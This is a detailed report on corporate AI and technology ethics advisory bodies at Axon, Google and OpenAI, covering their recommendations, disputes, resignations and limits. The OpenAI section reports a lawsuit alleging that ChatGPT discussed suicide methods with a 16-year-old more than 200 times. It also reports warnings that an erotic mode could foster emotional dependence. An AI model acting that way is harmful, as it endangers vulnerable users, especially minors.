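The board influenced how Axon built its licence-plate reader, but not whether it built one. Automated licence-plate readers are cameras that record passing plates, usually with the time and place, and alert police to any plate on a list. Axon told the board early on that it planned to add them to police dashboard cameras. In October 2019 Axon announced that its next model, Fleet 3, would include a reader, and the board published a warning about the technology at the same time, according to Gizmodo's *Axon Brings License Plate Recognition to Cops' Dash Cams*.

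The warning was the Axon AI Ethics Board's *Second Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), and it contained 15 recommendations. The members did not endorse Axon's decision to enter the market. They reasoned that prices were falling so quickly that the readers would spread with or without Axon, and they hoped that a large company with good controls would raise expectations of the others. Among other things, they advised that

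- police should not use the readers to chase people for unpaid fines;
- an officer should check the plate by eye before stopping a car;
- towns that stay out of federal immigration enforcement should be able to turn off immigration alerts;
- Axon should find the shortest workable period for keeping data and make it the default;
- no vendor should take a share of the fines.

They also called for laws on the readers everywhere that police use them, since Axon could control only its own cameras.

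The board updated its advice in 2020 when it learned more about Axon's Fleet 3 camera. After a series of meetings, Axon agreed to adopt nearly all of the board's ethical recommendations for the camera, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work*. This is good evidence that the board influenced the design, though it comes from the board's own secretariat and describes a promise made before the camera's release. It does not show how police forces later set up the camera.

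A less well-known case is the clearest example of Axon giving up something it had built. In 2020 the company developed a feature that let the public capture social media posts and web pages and send them to the police as evidence. Board members worried about privacy, faked videos and over-policing, and about the safety of people who used it to report police misconduct. Axon disconnected the feature from Axon Citizen, its platform for collecting evidence from the public.

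### Advice that Axon had not asked for

The board also raised subjects that were not on Axon's list. It argued from the start that Axon's real customer was the community, not the police department that bought its products. Axon responded by hiring Regina Holloway, previously of the Policing Project, as its first vice-president of community impact. She led a new coalition of community representatives who would comment on products. Axon also trained its employees on implicit bias at the board's suggestion and built the evaluation framework into its product development.

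Some of the board's other proposals had less effect. Members suggested new products that would make policing more transparent, but reported only that Axon's staff seemed very interested. When Axon argued early on that it could not control how customers used its equipment, members replied that it already controlled some uses, and urged it to design products that were hard to abuse and easy to audit. In 2019 the board thought the company was listening, but said it was too early to be sure.

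These are real contributions to Axon's agenda, since the company had not planned to create the job or the group. But the drone affair showed that they gave little protection. A shareholder, the Jubitz Family Foundation, later complained that Axon had announced the drone without seeking meaningful input from the community coalition, the vice-president or the ethics board, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*.

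### The Taser drone

In 2021 Axon told the board about Project ION, a Taser that police could attach to a drone or a robot. An ordinary Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so an officer facing an armed person may use a gun instead. A remote Taser might prevent some of those shootings.

The board spent about a year on the idea. With Axon's agreement, it considered only a small pilot in which police would use the drone instead of guns when approaching an armed person would endanger an officer. Before voting, members wrote down the safeguards they would want. Elected representatives would have to authorise the drone, and an officer would have to be at the scene. A supervisor would have to unlock the weapon before anyone could fire it, and the police would publish a report after every use. Axon would have to be able to disable the drone if a department misused it.

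Axon also paid for a review of research on whether Tasers reduce police violence. Only three of the studies provided any evidence about cause and effect. In Chicago, overall use of force rose by 10% after officers got Tasers, with no matching fall in the use of guns, although incidents of force decreased after Axon changed its training materials. In a British study, force was 23% more frequent on shifts with Taser-carrying officers, but the researchers had not assigned the Tasers at random. Las Vegas officers did use Tasers in place of more serious force, but only in a training exercise where they were in no danger. By the standards of step 2, this was weak evidence that Tasers reduce police violence. The board continued because police were killing more than a thousand people a year in the United States, and every member thought the possible benefit was serious.

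In May 2022 the board voted 8-4 against the pilot, even assuming that Axon would adopt every safeguard. Members started writing a public report to explain why.

On 24 May a gunman killed 21 people at a primary school in Uvalde, Texas. The following week Axon told the board that it was about to announce Taser drones for schools. Friedman begged Smith not to go public without consulting the members, and the board wrote a unanimous statement calling the decision "deeply regrettable". Axon announced the drones anyway on 2 June, then tweeted the board's dissent. Under the plan, a remote operator would fly drones stationed inside schools, using a network of live cameras.

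The board had never evaluated this use, and for years it had warned Axon against the real-time, persistent surveillance that the school plan needed. Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* reported Friedman's practical objection that drones cannot fly through closed doors. Smith replied on Reddit that they could travel through vents. Members also pointed out that many mass shooters wear body armour, which can stop a Taser from working.

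Smith said he had gone public because the police response in Uvalde had appalled him, and because in six months people would have forgotten the pain and would think mainly about what could go wrong. He denied ignoring the board, and argued that Axon had shown that "our board is not a whitewash" by publishing the board's criticism.

Smith was entitled to reject the board's advice, and the members accepted that he had done so before, but they objected that this time he had not asked for it. Smith stressed that Axon had launched no product, and the operating principles did promise a discussion before any launch. But they also promised that the board could discuss the pros and cons of a risky application while Axon was still *considering* it, and a few days' notice of a press announcement hardly met that promise.

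### Nine resignations and a pause

Axon announced the pause slightly before the resignations, telling Reuters on Sunday 5 June that it was halting work on the drone. In the same story, published by Al Arabiya as *Axon halts Taser drone work as some on ethics panel said to resign* (2022), a board member said that a mass exodus was under way. The next day, the nine published the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), in which they wrote that they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner". The Policing Project stopped staffing the board at the same time.

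Former members later described the pause as a response to the resignations, while Axon attributed it to public feedback. Both probably mattered, because the press had been predicting resignations since the Friday, but the dates alone cannot separate their effects. Smith called it "unfortunate" that members had left before Axon could hear and address their technical questions. In a longer statement in Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022), he admitted that his wish to stop mass shootings had led the company to move quickly. He described the school drone as "an idea, not a product".

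The nine who resigned included law professors, campaigners, a computer scientist and Miles Brundage of OpenAI. The former police officials on the board did not sign. All members had agreed that the announcement was a mistake, but some did not think it was a reason to leave.

Published accounts differ on how many members the board had when nine of them resigned in 2022. It had 11 members in June 2019, and at least eight people joined in 2020 and early 2021 while others left. The Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022) and Police Magazine both gave the total as 13. The former members later wrote that nine of 12 had resigned. Twelve is the best figure because it also fits the 8-4 vote, though there may have been a thirteenth member who did not vote. A 2025 Associated Press story printed in Sentinel Colorado incorrectly gives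 the number of resignations as eight, but nine people signed the resignation statement.

### The reasons for the 8-4 vote

The former members explained the vote in January 2023 in *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023). They had disagreed about whether safeguards would work in real police departments. The four who supported the pilot believed the safeguards reduced the risks enough to try it in a few cities, given how many people the police were killing. Some of them considered the requirement for approval by elected representatives particularly important.

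The majority doubted that police departments would follow the rules. Departments often fail to enforce their own policies, and officers rarely pay anything when a court finds against them. The board had designed the pilot for an ideal department, but if it succeeded, Axon could sell the drone to many of the roughly 18,000 police agencies in the United States, some of them very badly run. Vetting the agencies that bought it would not solve this, because officers move between agencies. A study in Florida found that, in any given year, almost 1,100 officers who had previously lost a police job were working for another agency.

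Members also worried that an operator who sees a person only as a figure on a screen might be quicker to use force. Some thought the case for the drone was much weaker outside the United States. In the latest year of data, police had killed eleven people in Germany and three in England and Wales.

The effect on other companies was harder to predict. If Axon went first with strict controls, it could set a standard for its competitors. It could also make armed police drones seem normal and open a market for cheaper ones without the controls, which might then push Axon to weaken its own. When the board advised on licence-plate readers, it had argued that Axon could set a standard, but those readers were already common, unlike armed police drones.

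### What the resignations achieved

Resigning together is one of the few ways an advisory board can put pressure on a company. The resignations from Axon's board helped turn a technical disagreement into national news and may have contributed to the pause. But members can resign only once. The board disbanded soon afterwards, so Axon no longer had to explain its drone plans to people who had spent a year studying an earlier one.

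The members could also explain their resignations partly because Axon had made its plans for the drone public. Their non-disclosure agreements still covered unannounced products, and Friedman and colleagues included only details that Axon had already disclosed. If Axon had quietly rejected their advice and kept developing the drone in private, they could still have resigned, but they would have needed its permission to give their full reasons.

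In April 2023 Axon said it saw opportunities to put "less-lethal" equipment on robots in the longer term, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. A spokesperson told The Markup that September that the company had no Taser drone for sale but was still exploring the concept.

The Ethics and Equity Advisory Council replaced the board in September 2022. Its members are community leaders, academics and advocates of restorative justice from the United States and Britain. Axon calls the council independent, but one of the company's executive vice-presidents led it, and it advises on only a limited number of early-stage products each year. A year after its launch, The Markup found no public reports or operating principles for the council on Axon's website, and found that the old board's reports were no longer there. Axon has since published the council's year-end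 report for 2023 on its page *Our commitment to responsible innovation*. The Policing Project still makes the old reports available, which is a good argument for having a secretariat outside the company.

### Face recognition in Edmonton

On 3 December 2025 Axon and the police in Edmonton, a Canadian city of more than a million people, began testing face recognition on body cameras, which Axon had agreed in 2019 not to pursue. Up to 50 officers took part. The cameras compared faces with a list of 6,341 people whom the police had flagged as violent, armed or otherwise high-risk, and with another 724 who had warrants for serious crimes.

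Officers received no alerts during the trial, so a false match could not cause a confrontation in the street. The software ran whenever a camera was recording, and trained officers checked the possible matches later. The Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) called this "Silent Mode". The trial could therefore test whether the software worked, but not whether it made officers safer, the benefit the police hoped for.

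Smith called the trial "early-stage field research" rather than a product launch. He said Axon had paused its work in 2019 because the technology was not ready, but that the technology had since become much more accurate and the rules for overseeing it clearer. He argued that testing in real conditions outside the United States would show what safeguards were necessary. Axon also said a human would review every match.

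Friedman told the Associated Press that he liked the idea of a pilot, but that this one lacked transparency and accountability. He wanted Axon to publish the tests behind its claim of better accuracy. He also thought that neither the police nor a vendor should make such a decision without involving local legislators.

Axon's case did not meet all of the board's 2019 conditions. The technology has improved, so the 2019 error rates may no longer apply. But the board had also wanted equal performance across groups, and Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle could still reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. The board had asked, too, for evidence of benefits and an open, democratic process. It had planned to judge for itself whether the technology was ready, but by 2025 it no longer existed, which left Axon to decide whether the conditions for resuming work had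 been met.

Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, provided some outside scrutiny. Her office received the police's privacy assessment on 2 December, the day before the trial began. The police argued that the law required them only to submit it, not to wait for a reply. McLeod answered that the law had no exception for pilot projects, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*.

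In April 2026, the broadcaster CBC obtained internal documents showing that the face-matching software came from Corsight AI, an Israeli company that Axon had declined to name. A "critical fault" had stopped the matching for a week, and the police had asked to extend the trial by three weeks into January, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. The documents also raised concerns about wording that could allow the sharing of sensitive data, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026). Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, said the trial had no legal basis. In Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026), she called it probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she had seen in Canada.

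The Edmonton Police Commission, which oversees the force, disagreed with McLeod about the law. It had reviewed the project in September 2025 and raised no objections, on the grounds that the police were only testing a concept. In April 2026 the commission was still expecting a report on the results before the police took any further action, and McLeod had not finished her review.

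## Google's external advisory council of 2019

On 26 March 2019, four months after the news that DeepMind's panel would close, Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), a group of outsiders who would advise it on AI. Google cancelled the council nine days later, before it had met or given any advice. Axon's board split with the company over a product, whereas ATEAC collapsed over the choice of one member. The argument about her raised the question of who is fit to advise on harm, which any company setting up such a body has to answer.

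### What Google announced

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, wrote in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) that the council would consider hard cases under those principles, such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. He planned four meetings in 2019, starting in April, and a published report summarising the discussions.

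The eight members were

- Alessandro Acquisti, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University who studies privacy;
- Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in South Africa;
- Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath;
- William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state;
- De Kai, a pioneer of machine translation at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology;
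- Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford;
- Dyan Gibbens, chief executive of Trumbull, a drone company;
- Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

In 2014 Floridi had joined an earlier Google advisory council, on the "right to be forgotten", according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Luciano Floridi Appointed to Google's Advisory Council* (2014).

Walker's post left out most of what an outsider would need to judge the council. It did not say how Google had chosen the members, whether they could request documents or see unreleased products, whether Google had to respond to their advice, or who would approve the summary report. Walker encouraged members to share general lessons from the work but did not say what they would have to keep secret. The longer biographies that Google (2019) released the same day did not include this information either.

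Walker added at a San Francisco conference that the council would have no set agenda and no power to veto projects, but that its reports would "help keep us honest", according to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an "AI council" to head off controversy* (2019). He also wanted to "see what agenda they want to set", according to a Reuters report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Global Council To Advise on AI and Tech Ethics*.

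People involved described the council's role differently. Walker told the conference that the council would review Google's projects and plans and help determine whether any of them broke the principles. Bryson (2019), in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, expected to "stress test" a face recognition policy that Google had already drafted. Google planned to spend a full day on this, at least a quarter of the time it wanted from members for the whole year. De Kai (2025), in *Raising AI*, wrote that Google had just spent six months building three levels of internal oversight, and that the council would bring these bodies views from outside the company's Californian culture.

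Members need to see confidential plans to review projects, but they need little more than the draft to criticise a policy. Google had also already filled the agenda for the first meeting, although Walker had said it was open.

Bryson's plans for that meeting give the best idea of what the council might have contributed. She wanted to ask whether the policy covered only faces, because software can also learn about people from their posture, voice and laughter, or the way they use a pen on a tablet.

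De Kai, who served "at zero salary", later complained that the BBC had called the council an independent oversight board. He wrote that it had no oversight role and that a group set up by Google was obviously not independent. Bryson added that it was not an ethics board either. Walker had used none of those terms in his post, but he had not explained what the council could do.

### From announcement to cancellation

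On the first day, some AI experts objected to both Gibbens and James. Gibbens had managed engineering for the Global Hawk, a US military drone, and her company worked for the defence industry. Critics thought the choice was careless because the protests over Maven had led Google to write its principles. Bloomberg's *Google AI Ethics Council Is Falling Apart After a Week* reported calls for her removal, but the staff petition that followed concerned only James.

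Acquisti withdrew on Saturday 30 March. He wrote on Twitter that he did not believe the council was "the right forum" for him to work on fairness, rights and inclusion in AI. He did not mention James and declined to say more, so it is unclear whether she was the reason.

On Monday 1 April a group of employees published an open letter calling for James's removal. Kowitt's *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with 'Anti-LGBTQ' Views Off A.I. Council* (2019) reports that the letter cited her tweets, including her opposition to the Equality Act, a bill to ban discrimination based on sex, sexual orientation and gender identity. By 5:30 that afternoon, 855 employees and 143 other people had signed it, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019).

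Published totals for the petition vary. The organisers reported "over 2,300" employees on the day they won, while James wrote of "more than 2,500 signatures". The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019) gives the most exact figure, 2,476 employees. The organisers also counted more than 300 supporters from outside the company.

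Floridi agreed with the petitioners about James but did not resign. Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019) quoted a statement in which he called the invitation to her "a grave error" and said he had personally recommended that Google remove her. The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council amid complaints* (2019) reported that he had not known in advance who the other members would be. He reasoned that he should first try to make a difference, and that he might have to resign later if he made none. Axon's members reasoned similarly and stayed for years before they left.

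Google announced the cancellation on Thursday 4 April in a statement first given to Vox, which published it in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (Piper, 2019). The company said the council could not "function as we wanted" in the current environment and that it was "going back to the drawing board". It did not mention James or the petition, or say whether the appointment had been a mistake.

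Closing the council meant Google did not have to decide whether James should stay. The petitioners celebrated, although they had asked only for her removal. James accused the company of giving in to "a rage mob". Bryson had expected Google to either defend its choice or correct it, and said that the people who had called her naive were right.

### Political breadth and disqualifying views

Google told Bryson that it had looked for people who had knowledge its staff lacked, differed widely from one another, would criticise it bluntly, and could still listen and change their minds. In a tweet reported by Bloomberg, she also said that when she had previously questioned some of Google's associations, the company answered that it needed diversity to convince society broadly, "e.g. the GOP" (the Republican Party).

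MIT Technology Review suggested that Google might have picked James and Gibbens to appease its critics on the right, noting that Google's chief executive met President Trump at about the same time. The timing proves little, but Bryson's account indicates that political reach was one of Google's aims. That aim need not be cynical, because a policy on face recognition affects people of all political views, and some of them may distrust it if nobody they agree with had a say.

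In *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*, James (2019) argued for a breadth of views on the council. She cited internet companies' control over the information Americans use and reports that Google suppressed conservative views, though Bloomberg said there was no proof of this. She took her invitation as a sign that Google wanted to treat a range of views fairly, and asked how it could now expect conservatives to defend it against "anti-business policies from the left". This last argument is a weaker reason to appoint anyone to an advisory council, because it treats the seat as part of a political bargain.

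The petitioners said they were not objecting to conservatism as such. One employee who helped draft the letter told MIT Technology Review that James was "a reactionary who denies trans people exist" and endorsed radically anti-immigrant positions. The employee's main argument was that some AI systems misidentify transgender people, and that AI failures tend to affect the same groups that Heritage's policies would harm. On this view, James would have been advising Google on how to protect people whose legal protections she opposed.

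The petitioners also argued that giving James a seat on the council endorsed her views as a valid basis for the company's decisions. For this reason, they called Google's defence of "diversity of thought" "a weaponization of the language of diversity" (reproduced in Boing Boing, 2019). They wanted representatives of vulnerable communities at the centre of those decisions instead. Liz Fong-Jones, a former Google employee who signed the letter, told Kowitt that staff had been asking the company to involve marginalised people in its discussions of AI and that it had done the opposite.

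Bryson and James both replied that members should argue with people they disagree with. Bryson said she would have tried to persuade James in meetings, and James wrote that the others had lost the chance to question her about her policies. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about bad advice, since six other members could have challenged James's advice even after Acquisti withdrew. But it does not answer the objection about endorsement, which concerns the invitation and would apply even if James never spoke.

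James also answered the charge of bigotry in personal terms. She described herself as "a 69-year-old black woman who grew up fighting segregation" and recalled that at 12 she helped integrate a white school in Richmond, Virginia, where other children stuck her with pins. She affirmed her "unconditional acceptance of every member of the human family". But in the article she did not defend her position on the Equality Act or say how she would have advised Google about systems that misidentify transgender people.

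Bryson did not dispute that promoting hate was wrong. She thought it at least slightly possible that including James was the "least worst option" if Google wanted global influence on something important. In a 2024 postscript, she noted that Trump allies had criticised James's leadership of Heritage, and that under James's successor Heritage had written Project 2025, a plan for a conservative administration. Bryson drew no explicit conclusion, but the postscript could be read as suggesting that James was one of the more approachable conservatives. This is weak evidence of how James would have behaved on the council.

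The value of a broad range of views is a reason to appoint a conservative, but not necessarily James, whose official biography described a long career in government and public policy without any work on technology. The case against her is stronger if the council was meant to assess harm to particular groups than if it was meant to test whether a policy makes sense to people across the political spectrum. Google had never said clearly which it wanted. None of the council's official biographies said that a member worked for an organisation of transgender people or immigrants, so the groups at the centre of the dispute had no obvious advocate on the council.

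Choosing another conservative might have prevented this protest, but Google would still have had to decide which views should disqualify a member. A rule against anyone who opposed the Equality Act would probably have excluded many Republican politicians and removed much of the breadth that Google wanted. If legitimacy depends on who regards a process as fair, as Cash and colleagues argue, Google had two audiences, and no single list of members could have satisfied both.

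### What a different appointment process could have changed

After the cancellation, MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* asked experts what had gone wrong. Their suggestions would have helped with different parts of the problem.

Ellen Pao, founder of the diversity group Project Include, said it was a huge mistake not to tell members who they would be working with. If Google had told them, Floridi could have raised his objection to James privately before Google publicly committed itself, and any member who could not accept the list could have declined without a public withdrawal. Sharing the names also helps only if members look into them. Bryson admitted that when Google finally emailed her the names, she was busy and put off looking them up.

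Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute, a research centre on the social effects of AI, wanted companies to publish their selection criteria and say exactly what a board is responsible for. Irina Raicu, who runs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, thought that more context might have changed the discussion. Bryson's list of criteria came out only after Google had cancelled the council. Publishing it earlier would have let people ask whether each member met the criteria, though the petitioners would probably have objected to James anyway.

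Sam Gregory of Witness, a human rights group, proposed a test for members based on international human rights law, which would rule out anyone with a record of discrimination. A company could then refuse a member on grounds that did not depend on party politics. But someone would still have to decide whether James's record failed the test, and she would have disputed a finding that it did. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, suggested paying affected communities to review products, which would give them a role regardless of who sat on the council.

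The experts also disagreed with Bryson about what the council's members needed to know. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, compared a council with only one philosopher to a law council with only one lawyer. Bryson thought the members needed as wide a range of knowledge as possible, and that not all of them had to know ethics. Lin's complaint makes more sense if the council's job was to judge what was right, and Bryson's view makes more sense if its job was to find what Google had overlooked.

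Showing a provisional list to employees would probably have made the most difference, since their opposition ended the council. Google would have learned of their objection while it could still change the list or prepare to defend it. A formation committee, which Schuett and colleagues later recommended, could have run that consultation and given reasons for its choices. If the committee had dropped James and the news had leaked, however, it might have caused a controversy in Washington instead.

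A better process would not have given the council more power. Raicu doubted that four meetings a year could change the direction of research or products, and Gregory wanted a group that could refuse projects. In O'Brien and Lerman's Associated Press story, *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*, Ben Wagner, an AI researcher in Vienna, called the council part of a trend of "ethics-washing". Bryson replied before the closure that Google was not "that stupid", and that companies worried about liability and so needed to show they had tried to build products properly. The council never met, so nobody can test either view. Bryson's later claim that people would be less safe without the council is also hard to accept, since it had only four planned meetings a year and no stated right to an answer.

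### What Google used instead

Google promised to find "different ways of getting outside opinions" but did not name any in its statement. It had already said in March, in similarly general terms, that it would keep gathering feedback from partners and organisations around the world.

Google's internal reviews continued. Walker had told the March conference that Google already vetted its AI projects carefully. The company had chosen not to supply face recognition technology for fear of misuse, but had released a lip-reading algorithm because it judged that the benefits outweighed the risk of surveillance. The three levels of oversight that De Kai described did not depend on the council. Bryson's list of press coverage includes a report from 7 April headlined "Internal Google Panel to Vet AI Projects Packed with Executives". Such a panel can know far more about a product than outsiders who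 meet four times a year, but its members work for the company whose projects they judge.

Anna Lauren Hoffmann of the University of Washington thought Google should look to its own employees, particularly those ready to stand with vulnerable groups. Employees had already helped end the Maven contract and had now closed the council. But on 22 April two employees accused Google of retaliating against them for organising, including a walkout by some 20,000 staff the previous November (Kowitt, 2019, *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts*). Google denied retaliating.

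## OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. The council had first met a week earlier, unlike Google's, which never met. Its members have since advised on tools for parents and for people in distress, and in January 2026 they unanimously opposed a plan to let ChatGPT write erotica for adults. OpenAI kept working on the plan, then shelved it in March under pressure from several sources.

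### The lawsuit, the inquiry and the members

When the council launched, OpenAI was facing a lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who took his own life in April 2025. His family alleges that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him more than 200 times, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, had also opened an inquiry in September. Ammon News' *OpenAI forms expert council to bolster safety measures after FTC inquiry* linked the council to this growing scrutiny of how the company protected minors.

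The dates support only part of that explanation. On 2 September, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had begun convening the council "earlier this year". The FTC opened its inquiry later that month, so the inquiry cannot be the reason OpenAI started. The lawsuit is harder to rule out, because OpenAI gave no date for the first consultations. In October it described them more modestly, as informal talks with many of the experts, and said it was now formalising them into a council.

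Launch reports named eight members, most of whom study how technology affects the mind. David Bickham of Boston Children's Hospital works on social media and young people's mental health. Mathilde Cerioli of the non-profit everyone.AI works on AI and children's development. Andrew Przybylski of Oxford studies social media and video games. Munmun De Choudhury of Georgia Tech uses computational methods to study online technology and mental health. David Mohr of Northwestern University researches digital ways to prevent and treat depression and anxiety. Tracy Dennis-Tiwary of Hunter College co-founded a company that makes therapeutic games. Sara Johansen came from Stanford's Digital Mental Health Clinic. Robert Ross, a former paediatrician, had run a large health foundation in California.

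None of the council's members specialised in suicide prevention, a strange gap given that OpenAI was facing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* (2025) repeated the news site Ars Technica's criticism of this lack of expertise, and added that more than forty experts had called for such expertise only a month earlier.

OpenAI could point to its Global Physician Network, a pool of more than 250 doctors. More than 90 of them, including psychiatrists, had already contributed to research on how its models should behave in conversations about mental health, and a smaller group that included crisis specialists was testing ChatGPT's responses. This answers the criticism only in part, because the doctors help to shape and test ChatGPT's responses, while the council advises on the company's broader approach. A suicide specialist in the network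 might therefore have no say when OpenAI asks the council about a new kind of product.

### What OpenAI promised and what it has kept private

In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), OpenAI promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings on subjects such as how AI should behave in sensitive situations and which guardrails would help users most, but it did not say how often the council would meet. The early discussions covered what well-being consists of and how ChatGPT might improve people's lives. OpenAI wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make", so the council has no power to approve or block anything. The council is separate from the safety committee of OpenAI's board.

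Some coverage overstated the council's role. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI establishes eight-member wellness council to guide healthy AI interactions*, wrote that its purpose was to "monitor AI safety and user well-being", but OpenAI had asked the members only to advise, pose questions and help define healthy use. Monitoring would require a right to data about what ChatGPT does, and OpenAI announced no such right.

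Outsiders know very little else about how the council works. OpenAI has not said whether it pays the members, how long they serve, who can remove them or whether they have signed non-disclosure agreements. It has published no charter or minutes and has not committed to answering recommendations. DeepMind's reviewers and Axon's board wrote public reports, so readers could compare the advice with the company's reply. OpenAI promised to share "what comes out of this work", but outsiders have had to rely mainly on product announcements that mention the council and on leaks to newspapers.

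### From eight names to six

By June 2026, OpenAI's announcement listed only six members, with Johansen and Przybylski missing. It still carried its original date and had no note of a change.

Johansen now works for OpenAI, which quoted her as its head of mental health and well-being product policy in *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (August 2026). The job probably explains why she is no longer listed, though OpenAI has not confirmed this or said when she joined. Przybylski was still a professor at Oxford in July 2026, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Andrew Przybylski*. It is unknown whether he resigned, finished an agreed term or left for some other reason.

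Przybylski's departure is unexplained. Nine members of Axon's board resigned in protest, but there is no report that Przybylski left over the adult mode plan. The missing dates also make it unclear how many people took part in the January objection. In March, Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* still described a group of eight, which may have been the figure from the launch.

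Johansen's appointment puts someone who has served on the council in a senior product policy role, which may help its advice reach the people who make decisions. It also shows the remaining members that OpenAI might hire them. Nothing suggests that this has affected anyone's advice, but a published conflict-of-interest policy would normally address the risk, for example by requiring members to step back from the council while they discuss a job with OpenAI.

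### Parental controls and Trusted Contact

The most specific contribution that OpenAI credits to the council's members was to the parental controls it introduced in September 2025, before the council formally existed. These controls let a parent link their account to that of a child aged 13 or over, turn off features such as ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and receive a notification if the system detects that the child may be in acute distress.

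While developing these controls, OpenAI consulted individual members about which ones to build first and how best to notify parents. It wrote that their feedback shaped the tone of the messages, so that they would "feel caring and respectful" to teenagers and their families. OpenAI did not credit the advisers with the idea of parental controls, or with persuading it to build a control it had not planned.

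It is reasonable to ask psychologists about the wording of alerts. A badly written alert could lead a frightened parent to punish a child who needs help, and teenagers who expect that reaction may hide their distress. But OpenAI has not published earlier drafts or its original order of priorities, so outsiders cannot tell how much difference the advice made.

OpenAI later credited the council with helping on Trusted Contact, a similar tool for adults. In February, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) said that OpenAI was working closely with experts from the council and the physician network on the feature, which it launched in May. An adult user can nominate someone for ChatGPT to alert in a crisis, and that person must accept the invitation. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact.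 Trained staff then review the case, and if they agree, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason for concern but no details of the conversation.

De Choudhury praised the feature in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), which identifies her as a council member. OpenAI also thanked the physician network, the American Psychological Association and suicide-prevention organisations. With so many advisers, it is impossible to tell which parts of the design came from the council. The suicide-prevention organisations' involvement does show that OpenAI found this expertise outside the council for at least one product.

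In a description of its work for Better Internet for Kids, a European Union initiative, OpenAI wrote that council members and the online safety group ConnectSafely had also reviewed a family guide to AI and tips for parents on talking to their children about it.

The council's influence on OpenAI's largest youth product of 2026 is less clear. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version for users aged 13 to 17 in which the chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. These rules address a danger that the council had raised about erotica in January, but OpenAI credited unnamed experts and developmental science and did not mention the council. Others had asked for stricter rules. In its *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry*, the Jed Foundation, an American suicide-prevention charity, called on companies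 not to offer emotionally responsive chatbots to minors at all.

### The adult mode dispute

Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. He wrote that OpenAI wanted to "treat adult users like adults" and was confident that it could keep minors out. The post surprised OpenAI's staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation. The council had met the week before, but there is no report that Altman asked its members about the plan.

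OpenAI scheduled "adult mode" for December 2025, then postponed it to the first quarter of 2026. In January it briefed the council on its progress. The members unanimously objected that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access it. One member mentioned users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, and warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder calls the objection a vote in one place, but neither its fuller account nor Engadget's mentions a formal ballot. By then OpenAI had told the members that it planned to go ahead despite their concerns.

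The council had warned that teenagers would get round the barrier to adult mode, and its concern about minors was well founded. OpenAI used software to estimate users' ages rather than checking everyone's identity documents, and at times this software classed about 12% of minors as adults. Around 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week, so that error rate would have given about 12 million of them access to adult mode without any need to evade the check, although many would never have looked for erotica.

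The Next Web, following the *Financial Times*, reports an error rate of about 10% for users in general, which may be a different measurement. Only mistaking a child for an adult bears on the council's objection, because it gives the child access to adult mode. An adult mistaken for a child merely loses access. OpenAI told the *Journal* that its system met industry standards and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof.

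Some employees shared the council's worries and warned that users might use the feature compulsively, seek more and more extreme material, and withdraw from real relationships. OpenAI planned to limit the first version to text, without erotic images, voice or video. This would have reduced some risks, but not the risk of emotional dependence.

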